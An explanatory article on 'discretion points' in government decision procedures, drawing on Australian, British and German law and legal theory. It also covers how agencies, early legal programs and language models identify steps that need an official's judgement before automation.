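# Discretion Points in Automated Government Decisions

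## What is a discretion point?

A discretion point is a step in a decision procedure where an official must either make an evaluation the law requires or choose among outcomes the law allows on the same facts. The official is the person with the legal power to decide, either directly, as with a minister, or by delegation, as with most caseworkers. Such steps are common in public administration. A licensing officer has to judge whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person", and a benefits officer may have the power to excuse a missed deadline.

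Discretion points matter because governments now use computers to make all or part of some decisions. A program can easily settle a step whose answer follows from data and a rule, but it is much less clear what it should do where the law has left the answer open. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, then an Australian advisory body, took the view that systems which make decisions themselves generally suit only the non-discretionary parts of a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for the Australian federal government, still advises agencies to seek independent legal advice before automating a discretion. To follow this advice, an agency has to know which of its steps are discretionary.

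### A procedure as a tree of questions

Most administrative decisions break down into a tree of questions, in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. Suppose a department must pay a benefit to any resident who claims it within 28 days of the event that gives rise to the claim. A resident is anyone whose address on the population register was inside the country on the day of the claim. An official may accept a late claim if there was good reason for the delay.

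| Question | What settles it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claimant a resident on the day of the claim? | The register entry | Deterministic step |
| Did the claim arrive within 28 days? | Two dates and a subtraction | Deterministic step |
| If it was late, should the department accept it? | An official's view of the reason, and a choice | Discretion point |

A step is deterministic when the established facts and the rule together allow only one outcome. If the register shows a domestic address and the claim arrived on day 19, the department owes the money, even if an official thinks the claimant is undeserving. Calculating a rate of payment from a formula in legislation, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman gives as an example of a traditional rules-based system, is also deterministic, however many variables the formula has.

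Now suppose a claimant files on day 41, having spent the first three weeks in hospital. Nobody doubts the hospital's letter, so the facts are complete, but the rule still doesn't determine whether to accept the claim. One official might reject it, thinking twenty days at home was plenty of time to fill in a form, while another might accept it because people just out of hospital have other things to deal with.

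Under section 33(2A) of the Australian Government's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* (2024), if a later Act says a person "may" do something, the person may do it at their discretion. A similar Queensland rule, reproduced by the online law library AustLII, adds that a person can choose not to use a power granted with "may" but has to use one granted with "must".

"Satisfied", by contrast, makes the official's own conclusion the condition for acting, rather than a fact that anyone could check. An example in the federal Act uses both words: a minister may give a person written permission if, among other things, the minister is satisfied that the person is of good character. The minister has to form a view of the person's character and then choose whether to use the power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that in decisions like these, the existence of particular facts does not determine the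 result, because the decision-maker also decides how much weight to give each fact.

### The two-officials test

A step is a discretion point if two conscientious officials who agree on every fact and on what the law means could still lawfully reach different outcomes or evaluations. Otherwise, it is a deterministic step.

Courts use a similar test when they decide how far a higher court may replace a lower judge's conclusion with its own. Those cases concern judges, so they apply to benefits officers only by analogy, but the reasoning carries over well. The High Court of Australia's *The King v HCZ* (2026) comes close to carrying out the test on real people. A Queensland judge had sentenced a seventeen-year-old to 14 years' detention for murder. By default, the state's youth justice law required him to serve 70 per cent of that, or nine years and ten months, before release. Calculating the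 default takes only arithmetic, but the court could bring release forward, to as early as the halfway mark, if it considered that there were "special circumstances".

The sentencing judge weighed the early guilty pleas, the deprived childhood and the signs that the boy might be rehabilitated against the seriousness of the crime, and found no special circumstances. On appeal, two of the three judges looked at the same factors, found special circumstances, and cut the period to 60 per cent, or eight years and five months. The High Court of Australia restored the original order. It did not need to decide who had weighed the factors better, because the provision allowed a range of outcomes on these facts and the sentencing judge's answer was within that range. The appeal judges could not interfere just because they would have weighed the factors differently.

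The range has limits, which is why the test includes the word "lawfully". An Australian appeal court can still intervene if a judge acted on a wrong principle, considered irrelevant matters, mistook the facts, overlooked something material, or reached a result that is unreasonable or plainly unjust. Administrative law holds officials to broadly similar limits. In the benefit example, an official who rejects a late claim because of the claimant's accent is outside the range. An official who finds no good reason for the delay when the claimant was in a coma for the whole 28 days is very probably outside it too.

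Whether a point is discretionary depends on whether the legal criterion "demands a unique outcome" or "tolerates a range of outcomes", as Justice Gageler of the High Court of Australia put it in *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v SZVFW* (2018). He rejected the idea that a topic is discretionary just because judges might reasonably differ on it. Polling caseworkers and counting disagreements would be the wrong way to run the test, because people disagree for many reasons, including that one of them has misread the Act. Gageler conceded that the line is "not bright", though clear enough to work with. Finding it is a matter of statutory interpretation, and in *HCZ* the court added that no single feature of a statute necessarily decides it. A reference to what the decision-maker "considers" suggests a range of outcomes, as does a wide spread of things to weigh. A plain yes-or-no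 question can suggest a single outcome.

The courts' line and the two-officials test give different results when a question requires an evaluation but the courts treat it as having only one correct answer. Australian appeal courts accept a range of answers on how to divide property between a divorcing couple, since no opinion about the fair split is "uniquely right", a phrase that Gageler quoted from an earlier judgment. But they allow only one correct answer on whether a driver took reasonable care or whether a company's conduct was unconscionable, even though judges disagree about such things often and markedly. The courts' line exists to divide authority between two sets of judges, whereas someone designing an automated system needs to know whether the established facts and the rule yield an answer without anybody having to assess anything. For unconscionable conduct they do not, because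 two careful officials could agree on everything the company did and still evaluate it differently. One of them has to make that evaluation before any court can correct it. Such steps therefore count as discretion points, and the definition includes the words "or requires an evaluation" to cover them.

### Hard questions that leave no choice

Some steps seem discretionary but are not. One example is deciding whether someone is a child, which the UK Supreme Court considered in *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009). Two young people had arrived alone in England, claimed asylum and said they were under eighteen. Social workers assessed both as adults, so the local councils refused them the accommodation that the Children Act 1989 provides for children in need. One issue was whether councils had a duty to accommodate a person who *appeared to them* to be a child, which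 would have left the decision with the councils, or a person who *was* one.

The court unanimously chose the second reading. Lady Hale explained that whether someone is a child has a right or wrong answer, though it may sometimes be hard to find. She contrasted this with whether a child is "in need", which involves several value judgements suited to social workers. Councils would still decide age first, but a court might have to settle the question if the dispute persisted.

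The two-officials test gives the same result. If one social worker thinks a young man is sixteen and another thinks he is nineteen, they disagree about a fact, and a reliable birth certificate would settle it. But even if they had a full and agreed account of a child's home life, they may still disagree about whether the child is in need.

Missing data works in the same way. Suppose the date stamp on a benefit claim is unreadable. An official may have to weigh a smudged postmark against the claimant's word, and a colleague might decide differently. The department needs a person for now, but only to find a fact, and a better scanner in the post room would remove that need. A scanner can't decide whether a claimant had "good reason" for filing late, but Parliament could remove that discretion point by redrafting the rule, for instance to allow late claims from anyone who spent at least 14 of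 the 28 days in hospital. The step would then be deterministic. The claimant who filed on day 41 would be paid automatically, but a claimant whose papers burned in a house fire would get nothing.

High stakes do not create a discretion either. The age question decided whether A and M had a right to be housed as children, but it was still a question of fact. In the invented scheme, a claimant loses the entire benefit if the register entry is wrong, while a dispute over a late claim might concern a few weeks' money. A department may sensibly want someone to check a file before it cuts off a person's income, but the reviewer is there to catch errors and has no power to choose a different result if the facts are right.

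### Automated decisions and decision support

The distinctions so far concern the law, and they hold whether a clerk or a computer works through the tree. The next two terms instead describe how much of the work a computer does. An automated decision is one that a computer system issues without a person deciding the individual case. Decision support is software that gives information or recommendations to an official, who makes the decision.

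The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes several things that automated systems do in government. Some make the decision. Others recommend one, show the official relevant legislation and policy at the right moment, summarise a file, or help to establish the facts by matching data from other sources. These other functions are decision support, provided that an official then makes the decision. A single procedure can include both automated decisions and decision support. In the benefit scheme, a computer could pay every resident who claims on time without anyone opening the file. For late claims, it could set out the dates, attach the hospital's letter and pass the case to an official.

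Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *AI and Public Law* (Sales 2025), a lecture to British government lawyers by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses "automated decision-making" for everything from machine learning to a computerised decision tree that guides an official in stages, so the term covers a good deal of decision support. Lord Sales also separates systems with a "human in the loop", where a person actively makes the decision and uses the software as an aid, from those where the human is out of the loop or "over the loop" and takes no part in individual cases. On the narrower definition, only systems without a person in the loop produce automated decisions. These include systems whose supervisor watches the weekly totals but never decides a claim. Systems where an official nominally decides but approves whatever the screen recommends are harder to classify. Sales suggests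 that lawful use may depend on real oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

### Other words for the same thing

"Discretion point" is a descriptive label with no legal force of its own. Statutes and official guidance describe such steps in other terms, which differ in scope. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) uses "discretionary power" to mean some latitude for an authority to choose, from several legally admissible decisions, the one it finds most appropriate. This definition fits the choice to accept or refuse a late claim, but it applies less clearly to deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless lists under discretion.

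English lawyers often distinguish judgment from discretion. Legal Action Group, a British legal charity and publisher, quotes a judge who found that one provision "affords scope for judgment: it affords no scope for discretion". On this view, two tribunals might analyse the same finely balanced case differently, but neither can simply pick the result it prefers. In *From Discretion to Expert Judgement*, Ruiz-Tagle goes further and objects to the usual definition of discretion as freedom of choice. Drawing on a study of English planning law, Ruiz-Tagle argues that this definition obscures how officials with wide powers apply expert judgement to practical problems under legal standards.

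That objection has some merit, since an official deciding whether three weeks in hospital excuses a late form would be unlikely to call the task a free choice. But the distinction between judgement and choice matters little for finding the steps that a computer cannot settle from the facts and the rule. Both leave something for an official to decide after the facts are established, and an agency that searched its legislation only for the word "discretion" would miss many of these steps.

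## What kinds of judgement can a law leave to an official?

Laws leave outcomes open in four main ways, and a single provision can combine several of them. Under section 501(3) of Australia's *Migration Act 1958*, for example, the minister may cancel a visa if the minister reasonably suspects that its holder fails a character test and is satisfied that cancellation is in the national interest. "May" gives the minister a choice, "satisfied" refers to the minister's own conclusion, and "national interest" is an evaluative standard, a legal test that requires assessment as well as fact-finding. The fourth way is to use a general word whose scope is unclear in some cases, such as "vehicle" in a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

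| Kind of judgement | Typical phrase | What the official has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of outcome | "may cancel" | Which permitted result to order, if any |
| Evaluative standard | "in the public interest" | Whether the facts are good or bad enough |
| State of satisfaction | "if the minister is satisfied that" | What he or she concludes |
| Uncertain word | "vehicle" | Whether the word covers an unusual case |

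An official can have one of these without the others. Oster (2008), in *The Scope of Judicial Review in the German and U.S. Administrative Legal System*, compares two German provisions. Section 35 of the Industrial Act requires an agency to ban people from a trade if the facts show that they are unreliable. The official has to judge whether someone is unreliable, but has no choice about banning those who are. Section 46 of the Banking Act says that the regulator "may take temporary measures" when a bank's obligations to its creditors are in danger. The regulator can instruct the managers, restrict what they do, stop the bank from taking deposits, appoint supervisors or take no action.

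A state of satisfaction can concern a fact or an evaluation. Suppose one law pays a benefit to anyone who lived in the country on 1 March, while another pays it if an official is satisfied that the person lived there on that date. Under the second law, entitlement depends on the official's conclusion rather than on where the person lived, and a court would usually ask whether the official reached that conclusion lawfully and reasonably. In the Croydon case, the UK Supreme Court had to choose between these two kinds of condition.

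### Condition and consequence in German law

German administrative law sorts these judgements by which part of a provision they concern. As Oster explains, most German statutes set out a condition and then a legal consequence. A *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of assessment, concerns the condition, while *Ermessen*, usually translated as discretion, concerns the consequence. In the Banking Act, for example, the condition includes whether a bank's obligations are "endangered", and the consequence is what the regulator does about it.

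In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, Covilla (2024) gives a simpler example. A town requires its health authority to inspect fruit sellers. If the authority finds rotten fruit, it must choose between closing the shop, fining the owner and publicising the matter in the local newspaper. No law defines "rotten", so an inspector has to judge whether the fruit is rotten and then choose a penalty.

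German courts treat the two judgements differently. When an agency has *Ermessen*, a court can't replace the agency's choice with its own. It checks only whether the agency failed to use its discretion, abused it or exceeded it. When the judgement is about whether the law's condition is met, the courts normally review it in full, because Article 19(4) of the German constitution guarantees people access to a court if a public authority violates their rights. A judge can therefore usually overrule an official's finding that a trader is "unreliable", even though that finding is an evaluation.

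A margin of assessment is therefore an exception that needs special justification. *Scope and limits of the margin of appreciation exercised by administrative judges* (BVerwG 2025), a speech published by Germany's Federal Administrative Court, lists several accepted grounds, including the marking of examinations, certain decisions of independent expert bodies, and some forecasts that rest on broad political or economic conditions. Courts also limit their review when a law requires a scientific assessment but science has no generally accepted method for making it, checking only whether the agency's assumptions are tenable.

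Some planning laws don't have the if-then form. Germany's Federal Building Code requires municipalities to weigh public and private interests when they plan land use, but no set of facts triggers a particular plan. Oster gives the example of deciding how much industry a city wants, which is partly a political question. Such a decision would be hard to draw as a useful tree of questions, because a single discretion point would contain almost all of it.

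German lawyers still largely accept the distinction between condition and consequence despite its many critics, according to *Diskussionsbericht zum Vortrag von Matthias Jestaedt* (Hwang, 2016), a response to a lecture on the subject. The distinction also affects automation directly, because section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act bars fully automated decisions that involve either *Ermessen* or a margin of assessment. However, the term "margin of assessment" is too narrow to identify every step that needs judgement, because it leaves out evaluations that a court can fully correct, such as whether a trader is unreliable.

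### Words with uncertain edges

The park rule comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it to explain why even a plainly worded rule can leave something to decide. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (Hart 1961), a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he observes that a car is obviously a vehicle, but that it is unclear whether the word includes bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates, which share some features with the plain cases and lack others. Someone has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough in relevant respects, and Hart regards this as a choice, even when there are good reasons for it. He calls this feature of rules "open texture".

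Rules about how to interpret rules reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they use general words too. Better drafting also has limits because, as Hart explains, lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't fully decided what they want. When a council bans vehicles from a park, it has decided that quiet matters more than letting people drive through. It has not yet decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car. Lawmakers could fix a rigid definition in advance, but they would be settling such questions "in the dark".

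Hart's American critic Lon Fuller thought that even the plain cases were less clear than Hart supposed. Fuller imagined a group that wanted to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to exclude it. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

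Taken literally, Fuller's argument would leave very few deterministic steps, since a computer would need to know a rule's purpose before applying it to anything. But cases like his truck on a pedestal are rare. A department that subtracts one date from another will seldom meet a case where the purpose of a deadline changes the answer, and it can provide for exceptions in other ways, such as a power to accept late claims. Fuller's example is a better reason to let people challenge a computer's result than to have an official do every subtraction.

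One can also accept Hart's conclusion without thinking that the nature of language makes it unavoidable. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that it is better to apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion. On this reading, a legislature could choose rigid definitions for some purposes and put up with the occasional silly result.

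Under the two-officials test, an uncertain word doesn't create a discretion point, because officials who disagree about whether a toy car is a vehicle disagree about what the law means. But a program still has no rule to apply until someone with authority settles the meaning. Once a court has held that toy cars are not vehicles, software can let every later toy car through. By contrast, deciding that one trader is unreliable does little to settle whether the next one is.

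### Weak and strong discretion

The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that public officers have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action or inaction. A police officer who chooses to let a speeding driver go, for example, is exercising discretion. By "effective" limits Davis meant those that actually hold an official back, so his definition also covers choices that the law forbids but nobody prevents. A discretion point is narrower, because it includes only choices and evaluations that the law leaves to the official.

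In *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin 1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes three senses of discretion. In one weak sense, an official has discretion if applying a standard takes judgement. For example, a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol may find it hard to say who they are, but he still has to follow the standard. In another weak sense, an official has discretion if nobody can review and reverse the decision. In the strong sense, an official has discretion if the order sets no standard for the decision. The sergeant would have strong discretion if his lieutenant had told him to pick any five men, though others could still criticise him for choosing stupidly or maliciously.

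On this scheme, a German official who assesses a trader's reliability has weak discretion. An examiner's mark also has some of the finality that defines the second weak sense, since a court will not re-mark the paper. A "may" power is closer to strong discretion but rarely amounts to it. The banking regulator can choose among several measures, but must use the power for its purpose of averting the danger.

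Dworkin drew these distinctions to attack the view, which he attributed to Hart, that judges have strong discretion when the rules run out. He argued that legal principles still bind them. His best-known example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave him the property, but the court refused, partly on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. The legal philosopher Roger Shiner denies that Hart's judges are free of legal standards in the way that strong discretion requires, but he thinks Hart's language and metaphors invited the criticism.

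### Why legislatures leave outcomes open

One reason legislatures leave decisions to officials, instead of writing more detailed rules, is that they can't predict which cases will arise. Covilla regards delegation as essential because it is impractical to regulate everything that public authorities do. But this problem is more serious for some subjects than for others. Hart points out that a rule against killing works well because very few circumstances make a killing acceptable, and lawmakers can list most of them. A rule that fixes a "fair rate" for every industry would work badly, because what is fair depends on many things that vary unpredictably. For some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, having a clear answer matters more than which answer is chosen.

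A second reason is fairness to people whom a rule would treat badly. If the invented benefit scheme excused only hospital stays, the legislature could add house fires to the list, but then it would have to consider floods, burglaries, and a claimant whose sister had always handled their post and had just died. The words "good reason" cover all of these and cases nobody thought of, but they help only if officials can recognise a good reason.

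Detailed rules are also expensive to write. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compares them with standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992). In his terms, a rule gets its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when someone applies it. Rules usually cost more to create and standards more to apply, so the better choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

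Suppose a detailed rule on late claims would cost $300,000 more to write than the phrase "good reason", but would save $60 each time an official decided a claim. The rule would start to save money after 5,000 late claims. A rule could easily be worth writing for claims delayed by hospital stays, which are common, but probably not for claims delayed because papers burned. A legislature could therefore accept any claim delayed by a hospital stay of at least 14 days and leave other reasons to an official.

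This calculation leaves out the effect on claimants. Kaplow argues for rules on this point, because people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. He also treats the complexity of a law as a separate question from the choice between rules and standards. A rule might list two acceptable reasons for delay or two hundred. Software makes the long list much cheaper to apply, which weakens the cost argument for standards, but someone still has to work out what belongs on it.

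### The case against leaving them open

Outcomes are harder to predict when the law leaves them to an official's judgement. A claimant who is thirteen days late can't tell from the words "good reason" whether a claim is worth making. The problem is worse when the law imposes a penalty, because people may learn what a standard required only after they have broken it. Different officials may also treat similar people differently, and researchers have measured how often this happens in several kinds of decision.

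Davis thought the worst injustice occurred where rules and principles gave officials little guidance, leaving room for emotion, political influence and favouritism. He was especially suspicious of mercy, and wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", a line the sociologist Albert Reiss quotes in a review of *Discretionary Justice* (Reiss 1970). If an official excuses late claims from people who seem respectable and applies the deadline to everyone else, each refusal looks like an ordinary use of the rule when its file is read alone. Reiss makes a related point about civil rights agencies, where it is often impossible to prove discrimination against one person but possible to show it across a group.

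Davis proposed to remove only unnecessary discretion and to control the rest through rules, openness, supervision, and review. He admired the US federal tax regulations, which then filled more than four thousand pages. He also noted that computers already did most of the work on old-age and survivors' claims at the Social Security Administration, leaving only a tiny proportion in dispute.

Reiss agreed that many of these proposals were reasonable, but objected that Davis gave no evidence that uncontrolled discretion caused the injustice or that more rules would cure it. Rules can be unjust too, and a very long set of them gives officials more chances to choose which one to apply. Davis had said the aim was to find the best amount of control for each power, but he never explained how. These are strong objections to a general preference for rules, but they don't resolve the narrower worry about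 mercy, since a legislature that grants a power to excuse people can't easily tell who benefits unless someone compares the cases.

The same argument returned when governments began to write laws with computers in mind. In 2018 the Danish government reached an agreement to simplify new legislation so that agencies could automate more casework. Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt write in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* (2020) that the policy called for "objective" criteria in place of "subjective" ones, and for wording that minimised discretion wherever possible. They think the policy treated discretion as one person's arbitrary choice. In their own study of Danish child protection services, they found that social workers exercised discretion cooperatively, by consulting one another and drawing on their skills.

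That is a good reply to the charge that decisions depend on one caseworker's whims, but a weaker one to the charge of inconsistency, because two teams could each consult carefully and still treat similar families differently. The Danish policy also carries the risk Hart described. An objective criterion such as a child's number of school absences would be easy to compute, but lawmakers would have to decide in advance what those absences mean for families they have never met.

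### If a standard has one right answer

Dworkin's attack on strong discretion leads to a more basic objection, that if legal principles bind the person who decides, phrases such as "public interest" may not leave the outcome open at all. In later work, including the article "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin argued that there is usually one right answer even when lawyers disagree about it. In his view, the right answer follows from the best overall justification of the existing law. He imagined a judge with superhuman abilities, Hercules, who could find it.

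Hart thinks a standard such as a "fair rate" has no single correct answer. An extortionate rate is clearly unfair, and so is one too low to keep the company in business. Between these extremes, in his view, an authority can only reach a reasonable compromise among conflicting interests. Disagreement among officials doesn't prove him right, because some of them could be wrong. Legal systems have not settled the question. Australian courts accept a range of answers for some standards and insist on one for others, and Covilla reports a similar debate in Spain about conditions that contain indefinite terms.

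Even if Dworkin is right that evaluative standards have right answers, an official would still be needed to find them. The sergeant's order may pick out exactly five men, but he still has to judge what counts as experience and how much weight to give it. Similarly, there could be a correct answer to whether a trader is unreliable, but a program that applies rules to facts couldn't reach it until someone had turned "unreliable" into a rule. The person who wrote that rule would be evaluating many traders at once without having seen their files.

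A state of satisfaction would also need an official, for a different reason. When a law requires the minister to be satisfied that a person is of good character, the minister, or someone with delegated authority, must have reached that conclusion. It isn't enough for the conclusion to be true. Even a program that was never wrong about character would not meet this condition unless the legislature changed the law to let the program's output count.

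Interpreting uncertain words is the kind of judgement that would least need a person. If "vehicle" has one correct meaning, a court or an agency's lawyers can work out whether it includes toy cars, and the software can then apply that answer without an official considering each case. Someone would still have to decide new kinds of cases, such as the first hoverboard, so the software needs a way to flag them.

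Dworkin's argument affects the choice of outcome less than the other kinds of judgement. Where a law truly permits several results, there is no single legally correct one for even Hercules to find, and the law gives the choice to an official. The range of lawful results can shrink in a particular case. German lawyers speak of a reduction of discretion to zero when only one option would be lawful, for instance because someone's life is in danger and only the agency can act. The official then has no choice left, but still has to examine the case closely enough to recognise that.

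## How are discretion points found in a statute?

An agency can find the discretion points in a statute by laying out each provision as a tree of questions and checking, at every step, whether the facts and the rule settle the answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies considering automation to map where a decision path involves judgement or discretion. To draw such a map, the agency splits the provision into conditions and consequences, marks the words that suggest a choice or an evaluation, looks for anything that narrows those words, and classifies each step in the path. Lawyers then check the result, and the agency repeats the work when the law changes.

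### Working through a provision

The naturalisation rules in the British Nationality Act 1981, for example, mix arithmetic with judgement. Under section 6(1), if the Secretary of State is satisfied that an applicant "of full age and capacity" meets the requirements in a schedule to the Act, he "may, if he thinks fit", grant a certificate of naturalisation. For most applicants, the requirements include having spent no more than 450 days outside the UK in the past five years, being of good character, and having sufficient knowledge of English, Welsh or Scottish Gaelic.

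The first step is to separate what has to be true from what happens as a result. Here the consequence is a certificate, and everything before it is a condition. Each condition becomes a separate question, even when two of them share a phrase. For instance, a birth certificate can show that someone is of full age, but not that they have full capacity.

Someone then highlights modal verbs such as "may" and "must", phrases such as "is satisfied" and "thinks fit", and adjectives that seem to call for an assessment, which here are "good" and "sufficient".

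The third step, checking definitions, court decisions and binding instruments, removes some of these marks and adds others. The Act defines full age as eighteen, which leaves nothing to judge, but it defines full capacity as not being "of unsound mind", which someone has to assess. Although "sufficient knowledge" of English sounds evaluative, regulations list the qualifications and nationalities that count as proof, so an official looking at an approved test certificate has nothing to weigh. There is no such list for good character. Home Office guidance describes what will normally lead to refusal, but it lets caseworkers depart from it.

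The agency can then classify each step with the two-officials test:

| Question | What settles it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant at least eighteen? | Date of birth | Deterministic step |
| Was the applicant abroad for 450 days or fewer? | Travel dates and a count | Deterministic step |
| If it was more, should the excess count against them? | A view of any special circumstances, and a choice | Discretion point |
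| Does the applicant know enough English? | Usually a certificate or nationality on the list | Mostly deterministic |
| Is the applicant of good character? | An assessment of the person's conduct | Discretion point |
| If every requirement is met, should a certificate follow? | A choice | Discretion point |

The third row comes from a separate paragraph of the schedule, which lets the Secretary of State overlook extra absences in the special circumstances of a case. Someone who stopped reading at the 450-day limit would miss this discretion. On this requirement, a program could safely pass an applicant who was away for 449 days, but it shouldn't reject one who was away for 451.

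Read strictly, "satisfied" applies to every requirement, including the count of days. But if nobody disputes the travel dates, only one conclusion about the count is reasonable, so the step is deterministic under the test. The test does not settle whether a computer can lawfully reach that conclusion on the Secretary of State's behalf.

Lawyers need to confirm the map because a programmer may spot the word "sufficient" but not know that the regulations exist. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends a team that also includes policy experts, technical staff and people who know how the service runs. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) tells agencies that want new legislation to consult the Attorney-General's Department and get legal advice before asking for a clause that would let a computer make discretionary or evaluative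 decisions.

The map of discretion points also goes out of date as the law changes. New regulations could list what counts as good character, or a court could give a familiar word a new meaning. Sometimes only a verb changes, as when a 2022 amendment to Australian social security law replaced "must" with "may". An agency can follow these changes more easily if it records which section, regulation or judgment each classification depends on.

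### Official lists of warning signs

The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives four signs that a provision contains a discretion. The provision may offer the decision-maker a range of options, or use a phrase such as "the Secretary may". It may require a broad judgement about a statutory standard, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or what the public interest requires. It may also require the decision-maker to consider whether they are satisfied that certain preconditions are met.

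The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists typical decisions instead of typical words. Its six examples are deciding whether:

- to commence an investigation
- to grant a person a licence
- a person is fit and proper
- a person has appropriate qualifications
- a person has made reasonable efforts
- a course of action is in the public interest.

The two lists only partly overlap. A search for the Commonwealth Ombudsman's phrases might miss a decision to start an investigation, since a statute can create an offence without mentioning the choice of whom to investigate. Some of the parliamentary drafters' examples are discretion points only under certain laws. For example, "appropriate qualifications" requires judgement if the Act leaves the phrase undefined, but not if a regulation lists the degrees that qualify.

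The drafters also suggest that an agency that wants a computer to make such decisions might need to write procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied" about something, or would always make a particular decision. In the invented benefit scheme, officials might agree that a hospital stay covering the whole 28 days is always a good reason for a late claim. That would separate an easy group of cases from the rest of the discretion point. Officials would need to be confident that the rule holds in every such case, and the drafters warn that parliamentary committees will look for systems that apply fixed criteria to decisions that should depend on the individual case.

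### Where the wording misleads

A search for "may" will turn up some powers that officials have a duty to use. The leading British case is *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford* (1880), in which a parishioner complained about a clergyman's style of worship and wanted the bishop to open an inquiry. The Church Discipline Act 1840 said "it shall be lawful" for the bishop to do so, a phrase that, like "may", grants a power without ordering anyone to use it. The House of Lords held that the bishop could refuse. But Lord Cairns said that such a power can come with a duty to use it, depending on the nature of the act, its purpose, the conditions for doing it and the people who stand to benefit.

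Suppose that under a statute a department "may" pay a benefit to anyone who meets five listed conditions. If the conditions cover everything relevant and the benefit exists to support those people, a court could well hold that the department must pay. The step would then be deterministic despite the word "may". It would be much harder to read "may, if he thinks fit" as a duty to pay. Australia's *Acts Interpretation Act* treats "may" as giving discretion unless the Act containing the word shows a contrary intention.

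"Must" causes the opposite mistake. Section 65 of Australia's *Migration Act* requires the minister to grant a visa if satisfied that the applicant meets the criteria, and to refuse it if not. The minister can't choose the result, so any judgement lies in the condition, as with Germany's ban on unreliable traders. Someone who looked only at the verb would call the step deterministic. Avoiding this mistake is one reason to split a provision into conditions and consequences before marking any words.

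Many uses of "may" do not give an official discretion. "The claimant may appeal within 28 days" gives the choice to the claimant, and "may not" usually forbids something.

If an agency wrongly marks a step as discretionary, an official spends time on cases that a computer could have settled. If it misses a discretion point, every case that reaches that step will be decided by a rule that nobody enacted, and the people affected may have no way to tell. It therefore makes sense to start by marking every word that might give discretion and then have lawyers remove the marks that are wrong.

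### Early legal programs

Computer scientists met the same problem when they first tried to turn statutes into programs. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published an encoding of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) explains that the program represented the Act as Horn clauses, which are rules that each give a conclusion and the conditions that together prove it. One such rule might be that a person is a citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act came into force and a parent was a citizen at the time. The program also used "negation as failure", meaning it treated a statement as false whenever it could not prove it.

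This worked well for the Act's many routes and exceptions, but it couldn't determine whether someone was of good character. The program could treat a vague phrase as a condition and ask its user whether the person met it. That is a sensible way to encode a discretion point if the user is an official with the power to decide. If the user is an applicant filling in a form, the program will take the applicant's opinion as the answer. Negation as failure adds another risk, because a missing answer could count as a finding of bad character.

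Anne Gardner, in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987), wrote a program to identify questions that needed a lawyer's judgement. It worked on exam-style problems about whether an exchange of messages had created a contract. When the rules used a term without defining it, the program checked common-sense rules about the term's ordinary meaning and examples drawn from past cases. If these all agreed, it treated the question as easy and answered it. If they conflicted or gave no answer, it marked the question as hard and left it open.

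Gardner's distinction between easy and hard questions differs slightly from the distinction between deterministic steps and discretion points. Whether a telegram amounted to an acceptance can be a hard question and still have one correct legal answer. Whether an applicant with a spotless record has good character is an easy question, but the step is a discretion point for every applicant. Still, Gardner's program could detect difficulty in a particular case, which nobody can do by reading the statute in advance. A council that had classified its park rule as deterministic could have used a similar program when the first hoverboard arrived.

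Neither program removed the need for a person to read the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators hold a similar view. They say that rules are easy to turn into code only if they are prescriptive, and that a person has to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement.

### Language models that flag open wording

Large language models can pick out the passages in a statute that seem to need judgement. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton 2025) tested two of them on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The models had to find vague, ambiguous, under-specified or abstract terms, and twelve people assessed their output. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.84 and Llama 2 reached 0.67. F1 combines the share of flagged terms that were correct with the share of correct terms that were flagged,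 and a perfect score is 1. Both models are now old, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. The annotators also often disagreed about which terms qualified, and that difficulty would remain with a newer model.

Some methods amount to a more elaborate word search. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which analyses Greek legislation, combines a language model with a count of phrases such as "subject to", "notwithstanding" and "except where", which it treats as signs of discretionary exceptions. These phrases do signal exceptions, but many exceptions require no judgement. For example, "except where the applicant is under eighteen" adds a branch to the decision tree but does not create a discretion point.

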